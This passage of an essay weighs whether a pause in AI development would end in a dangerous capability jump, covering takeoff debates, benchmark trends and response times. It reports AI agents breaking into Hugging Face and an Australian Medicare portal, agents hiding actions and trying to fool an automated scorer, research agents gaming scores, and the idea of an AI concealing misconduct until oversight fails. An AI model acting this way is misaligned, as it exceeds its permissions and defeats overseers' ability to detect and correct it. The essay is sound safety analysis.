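This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI returned to its old curve after the two pauses or resumed from where it had stopped. The pauses lasted about 25 days in total. At 14 points a year, the difference between the two outcomes is about one point on the index, which is too small to distinguish from the ordinary differences between models. The two leading models in September were two points apart, and nobody knows how good GPT-6.2 Astra would have been without the pauses. At recent rates, even a company that halted completely would take more than four months to fall five points behind.

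## What kind of capability jump the argument needs

A pause much longer than OpenAI's could end with a jump. "Jump" can mean a sudden change in any of four things: the inputs to AI development, the score on a benchmark, general capability, and the effects of AI on the world. The overhang argument starts with inputs and ends with effects, and a jump in one doesn't guarantee a jump in the next.

GPT-4.5 took more compute to train than GPT-5, but Epoch AI gives it a score of 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That is five points below o1, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier and which is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem at length before it answers. GPT-4.5 beat the previous best non-reasoning model by only about two points.

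A benchmark score can jump while general capability grows at its usual pace. In 2026, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, rose from about 0.5% to 62.7% in less than six months, while the Epoch index stayed close to its trend.

Even a jump in general capability may change little outside the laboratory at first. In a debate about how suddenly AI will transform the world (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day. This saves almost no time, because most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell the vaccine. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) describes an older case, the steamship Great Eastern of 1858, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners apparently never filled its holds, and it lost money for years.

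### The time between a warning and a catastrophe

Step 4 (the gain passes a dangerous level) doesn't require a discontinuity. What matters is how long AI systems spend in a band of capability where they are strong enough to give people a useful warning but still too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the band is *w* points wide and capability rises by *g* points a year, then

years between warning and catastrophe = *w* / *g*

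Suppose the band is 10 points wide on the Epoch index. At 15 points a year, AI systems cross it in 8 months, and at twice that rate in 4 months.

| Width of the band | At 8 points a year | At 15 points a year | At 30 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7.5 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| 10 points | 15 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 20 points | 30 months | 16 months | 8 months |

The 10 points are an assumption, since nobody knows where either edge of the band lies on the index. For comparison, OpenAI released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro eight and a half months apart, and their scores differ by 11.7 points.

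The first two rates in the table are close to measured ones. Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards, which it links to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. That change alone cut the time to cross a 10-point band from 15 months to 8, even though the index kept rising fairly smoothly. Whether 8 months is enough time to respond depends on how quickly institutions can act.

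A jump after a pause can skip the band. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, a three-year pause prevents 42 points of progress. If developers then recover half of that, capability jumps by 21 points. The jump clears a 10-point band only if it starts less than 11 points below it. If it starts 11 to 21 points below, it ends inside the band, and if it starts lower still, it ends below the band. So the pause is most dangerous in this respect if it begins in roughly the nine months before AI systems would have started to give useful warnings.

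If the warning causes the pause, however, systems are already in the band when development stops, and people have the whole three years to respond, plus whatever time remains afterwards. Even a complete and instant catch-up would then leave more time between warning and catastrophe than the 8 months under steady scaling.

### Thresholds, or weaker versions first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, have long disagreed about how wide the band is. Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly weaker one that transforms the world. He reasons that if it were worth raising a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, it would have been worth raising half as much six months earlier to train one that merely made enormous profits.

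Christiano called a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, so his slow takeoff is very fast by ordinary standards. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at its usual rate until AI suddenly killed everyone.

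Yudkowsky's main evidence is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the machinery of the human brain, but they have had less than a tenth of our impact on the world. A fairly small number of added genes produced an animal that could eventually build nuclear reactors, though its ancestors had never needed to. So small changes to a mind can sometimes produce very general abilities.

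Christiano replied that evolution was not trying to make chimpanzees useful, but AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so if general intelligence helps, they will build crude versions of it as early as they can. Yudkowsky answered that this is a reason AI might develop differently from apes but not a positive reason to expect smooth progress, and that the small, powerful change is still there for somebody to find.

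*Continuing the takeoffs debate* criticises Christiano's reply, but its author moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. According to a comment under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, the crux is whether AI developers would overlook simple changes like those that made apes much better at building up a culture. Such changes must have existed, since humans evolved somehow. If developers would overlook similar ones, there is an algorithmic overhang, most likely in methods that only help in large training runs.

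Yudkowsky also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny change in the input can have an enormous effect on the output. If each neutron leads on average to 0.999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if it leads to 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. After 10,000 generations, the first reaction has shrunk to about 0.005% of its starting size and the second has grown about 22,000-fold.

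Christiano's side has a good answer to this, because the approach to the threshold is visible. Below the threshold, one starting neutron leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons each one produces. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. Someone measuring the reaction would see it grow stronger well before it could sustain itself. Similarly, AI should noticeably speed up AI research before that research can carry on without people. Christiano expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. It might double the speed of the whole field, double it again six months later, and again after another three months.

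This smooth process is still very fast. If each interval is half as long as the one before, all the doublings after the first take only twelve months in total. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that Christiano's continuous takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view, so settling the dispute would change little about safety work. *If Anyone Builds It*, the online companion to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, concedes that the change from chimpanzee to human intelligence was continuous, and quite gradual from a human point of view. It was still too fast for other animals to adapt. Both sides can therefore accept step 4 without assuming a discontinuity.

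They disagree more about warnings. Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI able to hide 95% of what it does has good reason to behave well, because its operators would probably catch it misbehaving, but that it loses this reason once it can hide everything. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its ability to hide improved smoothly. Concealment raises the lower edge of the band. If the first convincing warning comes 8 points into a 10-point band, only about seven weeks remain at 15 points a year. He expected weaker systems to hide some of their bad behaviour too, but thought their operators would mistake this for obedience.

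Christiano made two exceptions to his case for smooth progress. He thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day became willing. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research rose from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. His case assumes that people use each new ability as it arrives, and a pause can break that assumption.

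Step 6 (steady scaling would have been safer) has better support if progress is normally smooth, because the interruption itself could then cause the jump. Thresholds of the kind Yudkowsky describes would produce a jump even under steady scaling. Consistent with this, *If Anyone Builds It* predicts thresholds and rejects the argument for racing ahead.

Events since 2021 have only partly tested the dispute. Christiano predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before any takeoff. Coding assistants have improved roughly in this way, but revenue has grown much faster than he guessed. He suggested that annual revenue from OpenAI's coding model Codex might start below $10 million and double each year, reaching less than $320 million after five doublings. Anthropic took in $17 billion from all its products in the third quarter of 2026 alone.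 Yudkowsky had said that much better coding tools within ten years would surprise him only mildly, so their arrival is little evidence against his view.

### Jumps in other technologies

The two also disagreed about past cases. Yudkowsky saw DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo as a break in the trend. Christiano thought the jump amounted to a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory had taken over from individual programmers. In a later discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he still felt that Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump.

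AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which its authors last updated substantially in 2020, offers a more systematic record. The researchers examined 38 trends in 21 areas of technology, the same case studies that Heninger later searched for catch-up growth. They measured each jump in years:

size of jump = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years since the last value

Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new record of 800 units is 100 years of progress at that rate, made in 5 years, which is a 95-year discontinuity. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

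Ten events in history caused jumps that were both large and robust. About a third of the trends contained at least one, but only 1.4% of new data points were jumps of this size. These figures are probably too high for technology in general. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers were looking for technologies that had jumped, and followed no formal procedure for choosing them.

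Some of the ten events fit Yudkowsky's picture. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. By the same measure, the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Grace notes that they relied on a newly discovered physical process, a sharp increase in spending, and a chain reaction that needs a critical mass. But they were not clearly a cheaper way to make an explosion, so there may have been no jump in explosive power per dollar.

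Other jumps came from smooth trends that crossed a threshold. In 1919, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Planes had been getting faster for years, but none of that progress counted toward the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly the distance. Intercontinental missiles caused a similar jump in the 1950s, because a missile has to travel extremely fast to reach another continent. Grace thinks someone who followed the trend in rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted it.

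Neither of the AI trends in the collection jumped ten years ahead of its earlier pace. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, wasn't ten years ahead of the trend either, though there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

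The size of a jump also depends on the growth trend one expects. The Great Eastern was about 400 years early if ship sizes normally grow by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and if that was the real trend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

The bigger problem with this evidence for step 4 is that the jumps it counts are far larger than the argument needs. AI Impacts ignored jumps worth less than ten years of progress. On the Epoch index, ten years of progress at the current rate is 140 points, while the distance from Meta's LLaMA-65B in February 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is 53 points. A jump worth one year of progress would skip a 10-point band.

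The arrival of reasoning models illustrates the difference. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above a record that was 12 weeks old. That put it about seven months ahead of the earlier trend of 8 points a year, which is far too small a jump for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. But o1-mini came near the start of a period of faster progress that has nearly halved the time to cross any given band. Grace noticed a similar pattern in the historical data, where fifteen of the trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in fourteen of those a change of speed coincided with a discontinuity. She made this observation quickly and thought somebody should check it.

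### Emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar dispute about language models. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected tasks on which small models did about as well as guessing while larger ones suddenly did much better, and called these abilities emergent. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

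Suppose an arithmetic problem has a ten-digit answer, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it solves the problem with probability *p*¹⁰. At 50% accuracy per digit, it solves 0.1% of problems. At 80% it solves 11%, and at 95% it solves 60%. As per-digit accuracy improves steadily, the score stays near zero and then rises sharply.

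Some thresholds may still be real properties of how models learn. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even when the researchers used smoother measures.

The scoring explanation is only partly reassuring, because all-or-nothing scoring is the right way to measure some dangers. A cyberattack with ten steps fails if any step fails, so a model's success rate can rise steeply as it gets better at each one. Evaluators who test each step separately could still see the rise coming, much as someone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen the intercontinental missile.

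### A steep benchmark and a smooth index

In 2026, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose more steeply than almost any in the older dispute. A model playing the benchmark's games gets no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. Its score depends on whether it finishes and how few actions it needs. The earliest results below come from ddxgz's *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* and ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The score for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, and the last one comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

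| Model | Release in 2026 | Epoch index | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | April | 158.7 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 157.7 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 161.1 | 7.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 167 | 62.7% |

Claude Fable 5 set the last record on the index before Astra, 162.5, in June. At 14 points a year, the trend would have reached about 165.8 by early September, so Astra was roughly a month ahead of it. That lead is too small to count as a jump, because Epoch AI's margin of error for recent models is about 3 points in either direction.

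The index and the benchmark can both be accurate because they measure progress on different scales. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, explains that the index combines results from many benchmarks and estimates how difficult each one is. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point on the index doubles a model's odds of success on one benchmark. A model 8 points below the benchmark's difficulty has odds of 1 to 256 and scores 0.4%. A model scores 6% at 4 points below, 50% at the same level and 94% at 4 points above. At 14 points a year, scores rise from 0.4% to 50% in about seven months. They are close to zero for years before that, and soon afterwards they have little room left to rise. An average over many benchmarks of different difficulty rises smoothly because scores on some of them are always rising quickly.

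The real scores fit this pattern surprisingly well. If we treat them as success rates, the odds rose about 20-fold in the 11 weeks between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 20-fold again in the 8 weeks between Sol and Astra. In July, someone could have extended the first rise to predict a score of about 43% for early September. But few people would have trusted a line through two points, and Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't fit the pattern, since it scored higher than GPT-5.5 despite a lower index.

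The way ARC Prize ran the test also affected the scores. By the time it tested Opus 4.8, it had reworded its standard prompt to invite models to carry notes from one move to the next, which may have helped the later models. Astra's score varied widely with no change in its weights. With the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%. TNW admits that its early coverage compared the 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness.

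ARC Prize nevertheless called Astra a "noticeable step-function change", and the details give Yudkowsky's side some support. ARC Prize found an almost binary pattern, in which a model that has worked out the rules plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they solved a game. With the second harness, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. But weaker versions came first, as Christiano would expect, and their scores were rising for months. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, so ARC Prize doesn't treat them as a substitute for the open-ended real world.

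Step 4 concerns the abilities an AI would need to cause a catastrophe, and these may behave more like a single hard benchmark than an average of many. If so, the 8 months in the band calculation could be too long. Only eight weeks passed between the model that scored 7.8% and the one that scored 62.7%, and in July someone could easily have taken the lower score as a sign that the danger was still far away.

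## From a fast jump to a catastrophe

The jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on a set of puzzle games harmed nobody. Even a jump in more dangerous abilities would end in catastrophe only if several other things also went wrong, and overhang arguments often leave these unstated. Step 5 (safeguards cannot respond in time and catastrophe follows) has to cover all of them:

- The new system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or somebody uses it to do harm.
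- The safeguards that should prevent or stop the harm fail.
- The system can act on a large scale.
- People cannot undo the harm afterwards.

### What speed makes worse

Speed has little direct effect on whether a system is misaligned or misused. A training method that rewards deception will tend to produce a deceptive model whether developers take one year or five to build it, and a jump doesn't increase the number of criminals. But a jump can hide a flaw by skipping the models in which it would be noticeable but still fairly harmless. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that some failures are too minor in weaker models for anyone to have written a test for them, although they could become dangerous in stronger ones.

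A fast jump in AI capability is dangerous mainly because it makes safeguards less reliable. Developers need time to test a model and learn how to monitor it, and measures that contained last year's model may not contain a much stronger one.

The speed of a jump is easy to confuse with the speed at which AI systems work. After the July intrusion at Hugging Face, the company told Fortune (2026) that AI agents let an attacker try more paths and replace failed ones faster, and leave defenders with more evidence to interpret. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Steady scaling also produces agents that work this fast. A jump makes them more dangerous only because defenders have had less time to prepare.

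The scale on which a system can act depends mainly on how many copies its owner (or a thief) can run. The example cluster above could run 58,000 copies no matter how slowly its developer had reached that point. A long pause may leave more chips, and so allow more copies, but this effect comes from the size of the stock and would remain even if officials released the chips slowly.

Some harms are irreversible however slowly they happen. Nobody can undo human extinction or be sure of recovering every copy of a stolen model. Speed matters more for harms that spread, because defenders who stop the spread on the first day may be able to repair damage that would be permanent after a month.

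Suppose, with made-up numbers, that under steady scaling the first condition has a 40% chance of holding and each of the others has a 50% chance, given the ones before it. The probability of catastrophe is then 5%. If a jump raises the chance that safeguards fail to 90% and changes nothing else, the probability rises to 9%. Even if the jump made safeguards certain to fail, the probability would reach only 10%, because their chance of failing would have doubled from 50%.

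If safeguards would fail only 10% of the time under steady scaling, the same jump raises the probability of catastrophe ninefold, from 1% to 9%. So the overhang argument should most worry people who trust institutions to cope when given enough time. People who expect safeguards to fail anyway have more reason to fear AI development at any speed, and a jump adds less to the risk they already see.

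### What the time is for

In an essay on restraining AI development, written in a personal capacity, Anthropic employee Joe Carlsmith argues that developers need enough time at each stage to make sure the systems they build in the next stage won't destroy humanity. An overhang could deny them that time by merging several stages into one.

AI Impacts suggested that time is more useful "near the end", when safety researchers can study stronger models and have a clearer idea of what dangerous ones will look like. Politicians may also be more ready to act by then. If so, losing a month just before dangerous AI arrives would do more harm than losing a month today.

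Safety research is only one use of the time. Hospitals and power companies also have to repair their software before criminals can easily get models that find its weaknesses. AI Impacts thought that society can prepare properly only if companies deploy AI widely, though alarming demonstrations could partly substitute for this. Safety researchers need access to the models, but those models don't have to be public. During a pause on training, people can therefore adapt to existing models, but they learn little about the ones that will follow. One way restraint could backfire, according to Carlsmith, is that built-up progress might reach a civilisation that hasn't adapted to it.

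Governments also need time to write rules and find out whether they work. Carlsmith prefers rules that require developers to meet a safety standard at each new level of capability before they go on. He thinks it is misleading to picture one long pause that ends when "the dam breaks". If the rules he prefers survived the end of a pause, some safeguards would already be in place after a jump.

### Advanced models or a long chain of work

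How harmful an overhang is depends on what kind of safety research is most useful. Many people who fear overhangs think most of the progress will come from studying advanced models. Soares has argued instead that alignment needs a lot of serial work, in which each idea builds on an earlier one that may have taken years to find. Hiring more researchers does little to speed up this work, but much of it can begin before advanced models exist.

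Suppose that with steady scaling, dangerous AI is five years away and researchers will have advanced models for the last two of those years. Now suppose developers instead pause for three years, then cover the same ground twice as fast.

| | Steady scaling | Pause, then progress at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Time until dangerous AI | 5 years | 5.5 years |
| Time with advanced models | 2 years | 1 year |

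The pause loses a year for someone who cares only about time with advanced models. If only the length of the chain matters, the overhang reduces the pause's benefit from three extra years to six months but doesn't make the pause harmful.

Even if development returned completely and instantly to the old curve, dangerous AI would still arrive after five years, as it would have without the pause. On the serial view, the overhang would do harm only if developers overshot the old curve or the pause disrupted the safety research itself.

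The overhang is most harmful when the serial work also needs advanced models. For example, ten experiments that each take two months and depend on the previous result need twenty months in total. They can be finished if advanced models are available for two years but not if they are available for only one, and a thousand extra researchers would not change that. Neither of the two views in its pure form describes this case, which supports step 5 more strongly than either view does.

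Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers could finish the chain. According to Carlsmith, they want to use a pause to make people more intelligent and then have those people solve alignment. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade, because scientists would have to develop the methods and the enhanced people would still have to do the research. On that timescale, it hardly matters whether the last stretch of AI development takes one year or two. A likely jump at the end becomes a reason to continue the pause until the alignment work is finished.

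But Carlsmith doubts that governments could sustain a pause for decades, mainly because it is hard to check whether a rival is secretly improving its algorithms. He thinks a pause of a few years is more realistic, and that those years would be the most valuable for alignment research. If he is right about how long a pause can last and Soares is right about how long the work takes, the jump will come before it is finished.

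### Response times in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of how long developers and governments take to respond. In one, an intrusion at Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was safe. On 20 July, about a week after the intrusion had ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents had carried it out. It later conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

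Hugging Face could defend itself without waiting for this answer. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. It therefore responded much faster than OpenAI, although OpenAI was the one that could have stopped the agents at the source.

The second response was far slower. In June, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Most of the dates below come from documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

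| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI has documented the intrusion by this date | 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| The agency confirms the weakness | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 92 |
| The government accepts a review's recommendations | 10 November | 144 |

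More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI had a record of what its model had done. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that the company found the intrusion in a review of past activity begun after the Hugging Face incident. Without that incident, OpenAI might have taken even longer to find it. Australia's systems also missed the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister wanted investigators to find out why.

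Another four weeks passed before OpenAI told the agency, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

New rules will take longer. One of the review's 18 recommendations is that officials consider deadlines for reporting such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty to report and sets no start date. The government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

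At recent rates of progress, AI systems would spend eight months in a 10-point warning band, and the 92 days are more than a third of that time. At twice those rates, the systems would spend four months in the band, and the 92 days would be about three quarters of that. If dangerous failures came to light as slowly as this one, a fast jump could leave governments almost no time to act on a warning.

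People would probably respond to a catastrophe in less than 92 days, though. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had opened patient records, and nothing visibly broke, so the intrusion was easy to overlook. People would notice a regional power cut within minutes, and they would probably hurry more if lives were at stake.

However, a serious threat could go unnoticed for longer, because a system planning something large would have a strong reason to hide it. The agents in July concealed some of their actions, although the outside investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to fool a test's automated scorer. Measured delays also leave out any intrusion that nobody has found yet. Two incidents involving one company's internal models, which ran without the usual safeguards, are too little evidence to show which effect is larger.

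They do show which parts of the response could be faster. A reporting deadline could have removed most of the four weeks between OpenAI's record and its email, but shortening the 54 days before that would require better monitoring. OpenAI was quicker in September, when it took 11 days from noticing another agent's misconduct to restarting training under tighter restrictions. Response time therefore varies, and a developer can reduce it by preparing before a jump.

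### Whether safety research would speed up too

Safety research will keep pace with capability only if both accelerate by about the same factor. So AI could speed up safety research along with everything else, as a natural reply to step 5 points out, and safety could still fall behind. If capability advances four times as fast as before and safety research only twice as fast, then by the time any given level of capability arrives, researchers will have done half as much safety work as they would have without the speedup.

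Chen and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a large speed-up is possible, at least for some problems. They had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to correct ten known failures in small models, such as deception and giving in to a user's false beliefs. For each failure, five agents read earlier research, wrote training methods and shared their results. Each trial took about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and the agents could work for up to 48 hours.

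The best methods reduced all ten failures and largely preserved the models' other abilities. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents outperformed the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

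Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a fair comparison. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But the experiment does show that agents can test many plausible methods cheaply. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

An overhang raises the harder problem of using an existing model to make a stronger successor safe. Chen and colleagues tried this by having Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the 72% scored by the version Anthropic released.

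The two models in this test were only 2 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If developers recover half of the progress lost in a three-year pause, the gap is 21 points. The result is weak evidence about whether a model could check a successor that much stronger. The successor would probably be a better safety researcher, but people would first have to know whether they could trust its work.

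The agents also relied on quick tests to work fast. If five agents share 150 attempts, each makes 30. If the failure showed up only after an AI had worked on a task for three days, the same search would take 90 days instead of two. Chen and colleagues expect some of the harder failures to take this long to appear, and worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. New failures are harder still, because there may be no test for them yet. When the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, their gains did not carry over to others.

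Developers also can't assume that the agents are honest. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. An agent that tried harder might manipulate the tests meant to show whether its successor is safe.

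So the reply weakens step 5 for familiar failures with fast, reliable tests, but much less for new or slow ones. Automated research also makes the time before a jump more valuable. During a three-year pause, a developer could run more than 500 such 48-hour searches one after another, though the gains would shrink as the agents used up the easy improvements. Carlsmith points out that a pause would have to leave safety researchers enough compute and access to capable models to do this work.

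### Catastrophe without a jump

Gradual progress can satisfy the same four conditions. Banks might hand lending decisions to AI systems, then ministries might hand over their budgets and armies their planning. Each system would work well by the measures its owner checks, but would slightly neglect things that people care about and nobody measures. Any organisation that kept human staff would be slower and more expensive than its competitors.

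No single handover of work to AI systems looks like an emergency, so safeguards that depend on somebody raising an alarm may never take effect. The systems act on a large scale because everyone has adopted them. After twenty years, few people may know how to do the work, and those who profit from the systems may be powerful enough to stop people from taking it back. In this scenario, people have plenty of time to respond at every point but fail to use it.

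This story is speculative, and the slow pace it describes gives people more chances to change course. But extra time helps only if someone has both the power to respond and a reason to do so. Repeated small incidents might lead to better rules, or people might get used to the incidents.

A gradual catastrophe of this kind could follow a pause as easily as it could follow steady scaling. If it adds the same risk in every case, the break-even probability for a pause doesn't change. That probability shifts in favour of pausing if people would use the time to write rules they would otherwise put off. It shifts against pausing if they would put off the rules anyway and then also have to deal with a jump.

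## Whether an overhang is a reason to scale now

Even if a long pause would end in a dangerous jump, pausing might still be safer than carrying on. Step 6, the claim that steady scaling would have been safer, therefore needs its own argument. Altman made the best-known one in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), a statement of OpenAI's plans.

### Altman's argument

Altman wrote that AGI could arrive soon or late, and that the takeoff after it could be slow or fast. He said many people at OpenAI thought the safest of the four combinations was an early AGI with a slow takeoff. He argued that if AGI came early, coordination seemed easier and a slow takeoff was more likely, because there would be "less of a compute overhang". A slow takeoff would give people more time to learn how to make AI safe and to adapt to it.

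Altman stated the part about compute in a single clause. Written out, it presumably goes like this:

1. The world has more computing power every year.
2. If AGI arrives early, there will be less computing power for running copies of it and developing its successors.
3. With less computing power, AI will improve more slowly after AGI arrives.
4. Slower improvement is safer.

If all four hold, an early AGI is safer than a late one, other things being equal.

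In the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*, the passage puzzled one reader because a short timeline can also go with a large training-compute overhang. Another thought Altman meant that if people put off work on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI could probably run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

AGI could be ten years away for two different reasons. Developers might need ten years of work, or they might stop for ten years and then build it almost at once. In the first case, they use new chips as they arrive, so less of an overhang builds up. The overhang argument is therefore a better reason not to stop than it is to hurry.

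The case for scaling now also depends on three assumptions: that hurrying doesn't increase the supply of chips, that developers who scale up use up the spare chips, and that early AI systems give useful warnings without being dangerous themselves.

### Hurrying adds chips

Manufacturers make more chips when AI developers order more. The computing power manufacturers sold grew especially fast in 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Developers can place large orders mainly because their models keep improving and bring in money, so faster progress in AI leads to more chips.

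Suppose that without any hurry AGI would take *T* years, and the world's computing power would grow by a factor of *b* each year. If developers hurry, it grows by a larger factor, *g*. The world will have less computing power when AGI arrives only if the hurried developers finish in fewer than

*T* × log(*b*) / log(*g*) years

If *T* is 10, *b* is 1.5 and *g* is 2.5, they have 4.4 years. Without hurrying, AGI would arrive when computing power had grown 58-fold. If AGI took five years with hurrying, computing power would have grown 98-fold, and the attempt to avoid an overhang would have made it larger. The value of *g* is close to the recent rate, but the value of *b* is a guess, since nobody knows how fast computing power would have grown without a race.

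Altman later tried to raise money for making AI chips. Lovely's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* contrasted these plans with the 2023 argument. Yudkowsky and Soares, on If Anyone Builds It, call the argument an excuse that proved "hollow" when Altman rushed to build far more computing hardware. One reader on LessWrong suspected that Altman had found a justification for what he wanted to do anyway. Another defended him by noting that OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-4 to avoid speeding up AI development.

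Altman's conduct is evidence of how far he believed the argument, but an argument can be sound even if the person making it ignores it. His conduct is also relevant to the assumption about supply, because one of the people who most wanted AGI early was trying to increase the number of chips.

### What scaling does use up

The best defence of Altman's argument is that buying more chips doesn't necessarily increase the overhang. By the rough estimate given earlier, OpenAI's final training run would occupy about a fifth of its fleet for 90 days, so a run of the same length could be at most about five times as large. If OpenAI's training runs grow in proportion to its fleet, that limit stays the same.

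Suppose a law freezes the size of training runs for three years while the fleet grows 2.5x a year. The factor rises to 5 × 2.5³, or about 78. Steady scaling does avoid this reserve.

But scaling now avoids only training-compute overhang. Run-time overhang still grows with the number of chips, whether or not a law limits training. Scaling also doesn't use up algorithmic overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that needs a significant share of the world's computing power, as supporters of scaling now hope it will. In their scenario, that AI might still discover algorithms and chip designs that soon allow a thousand smarter-than-human AIs, each thinking thousands of times faster than people.

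The defence also compares steady scaling only with a pause in which training stops growing but the stock of chips continues to grow. If the stock had stopped growing too, the factor would have stayed at five.

### Learning from early systems

Altman thought safety and capability often have to advance together, because OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would learn to build safe AI by encountering smarter and smarter systems as fast as possible. Developers grow these systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece. Nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want, and growing more of them sooner doesn't solve this problem.

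Events in 2026 support Altman on one point, that at least some warnings come from systems still too weak to do irreparable harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without causing a catastrophe, and OpenAI then paused some training and tightened its controls.

A warning is useful only if developers slow down in response, and Altman accepted this. He thought coordinated slowdowns at critical moments would probably be important, and that the most advanced projects might at some point have to limit how fast they increase the compute they use for new models. By his own reasoning, such a limit would build up an overhang unless growth in the chip supply slowed too.

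### An early start and a late pause

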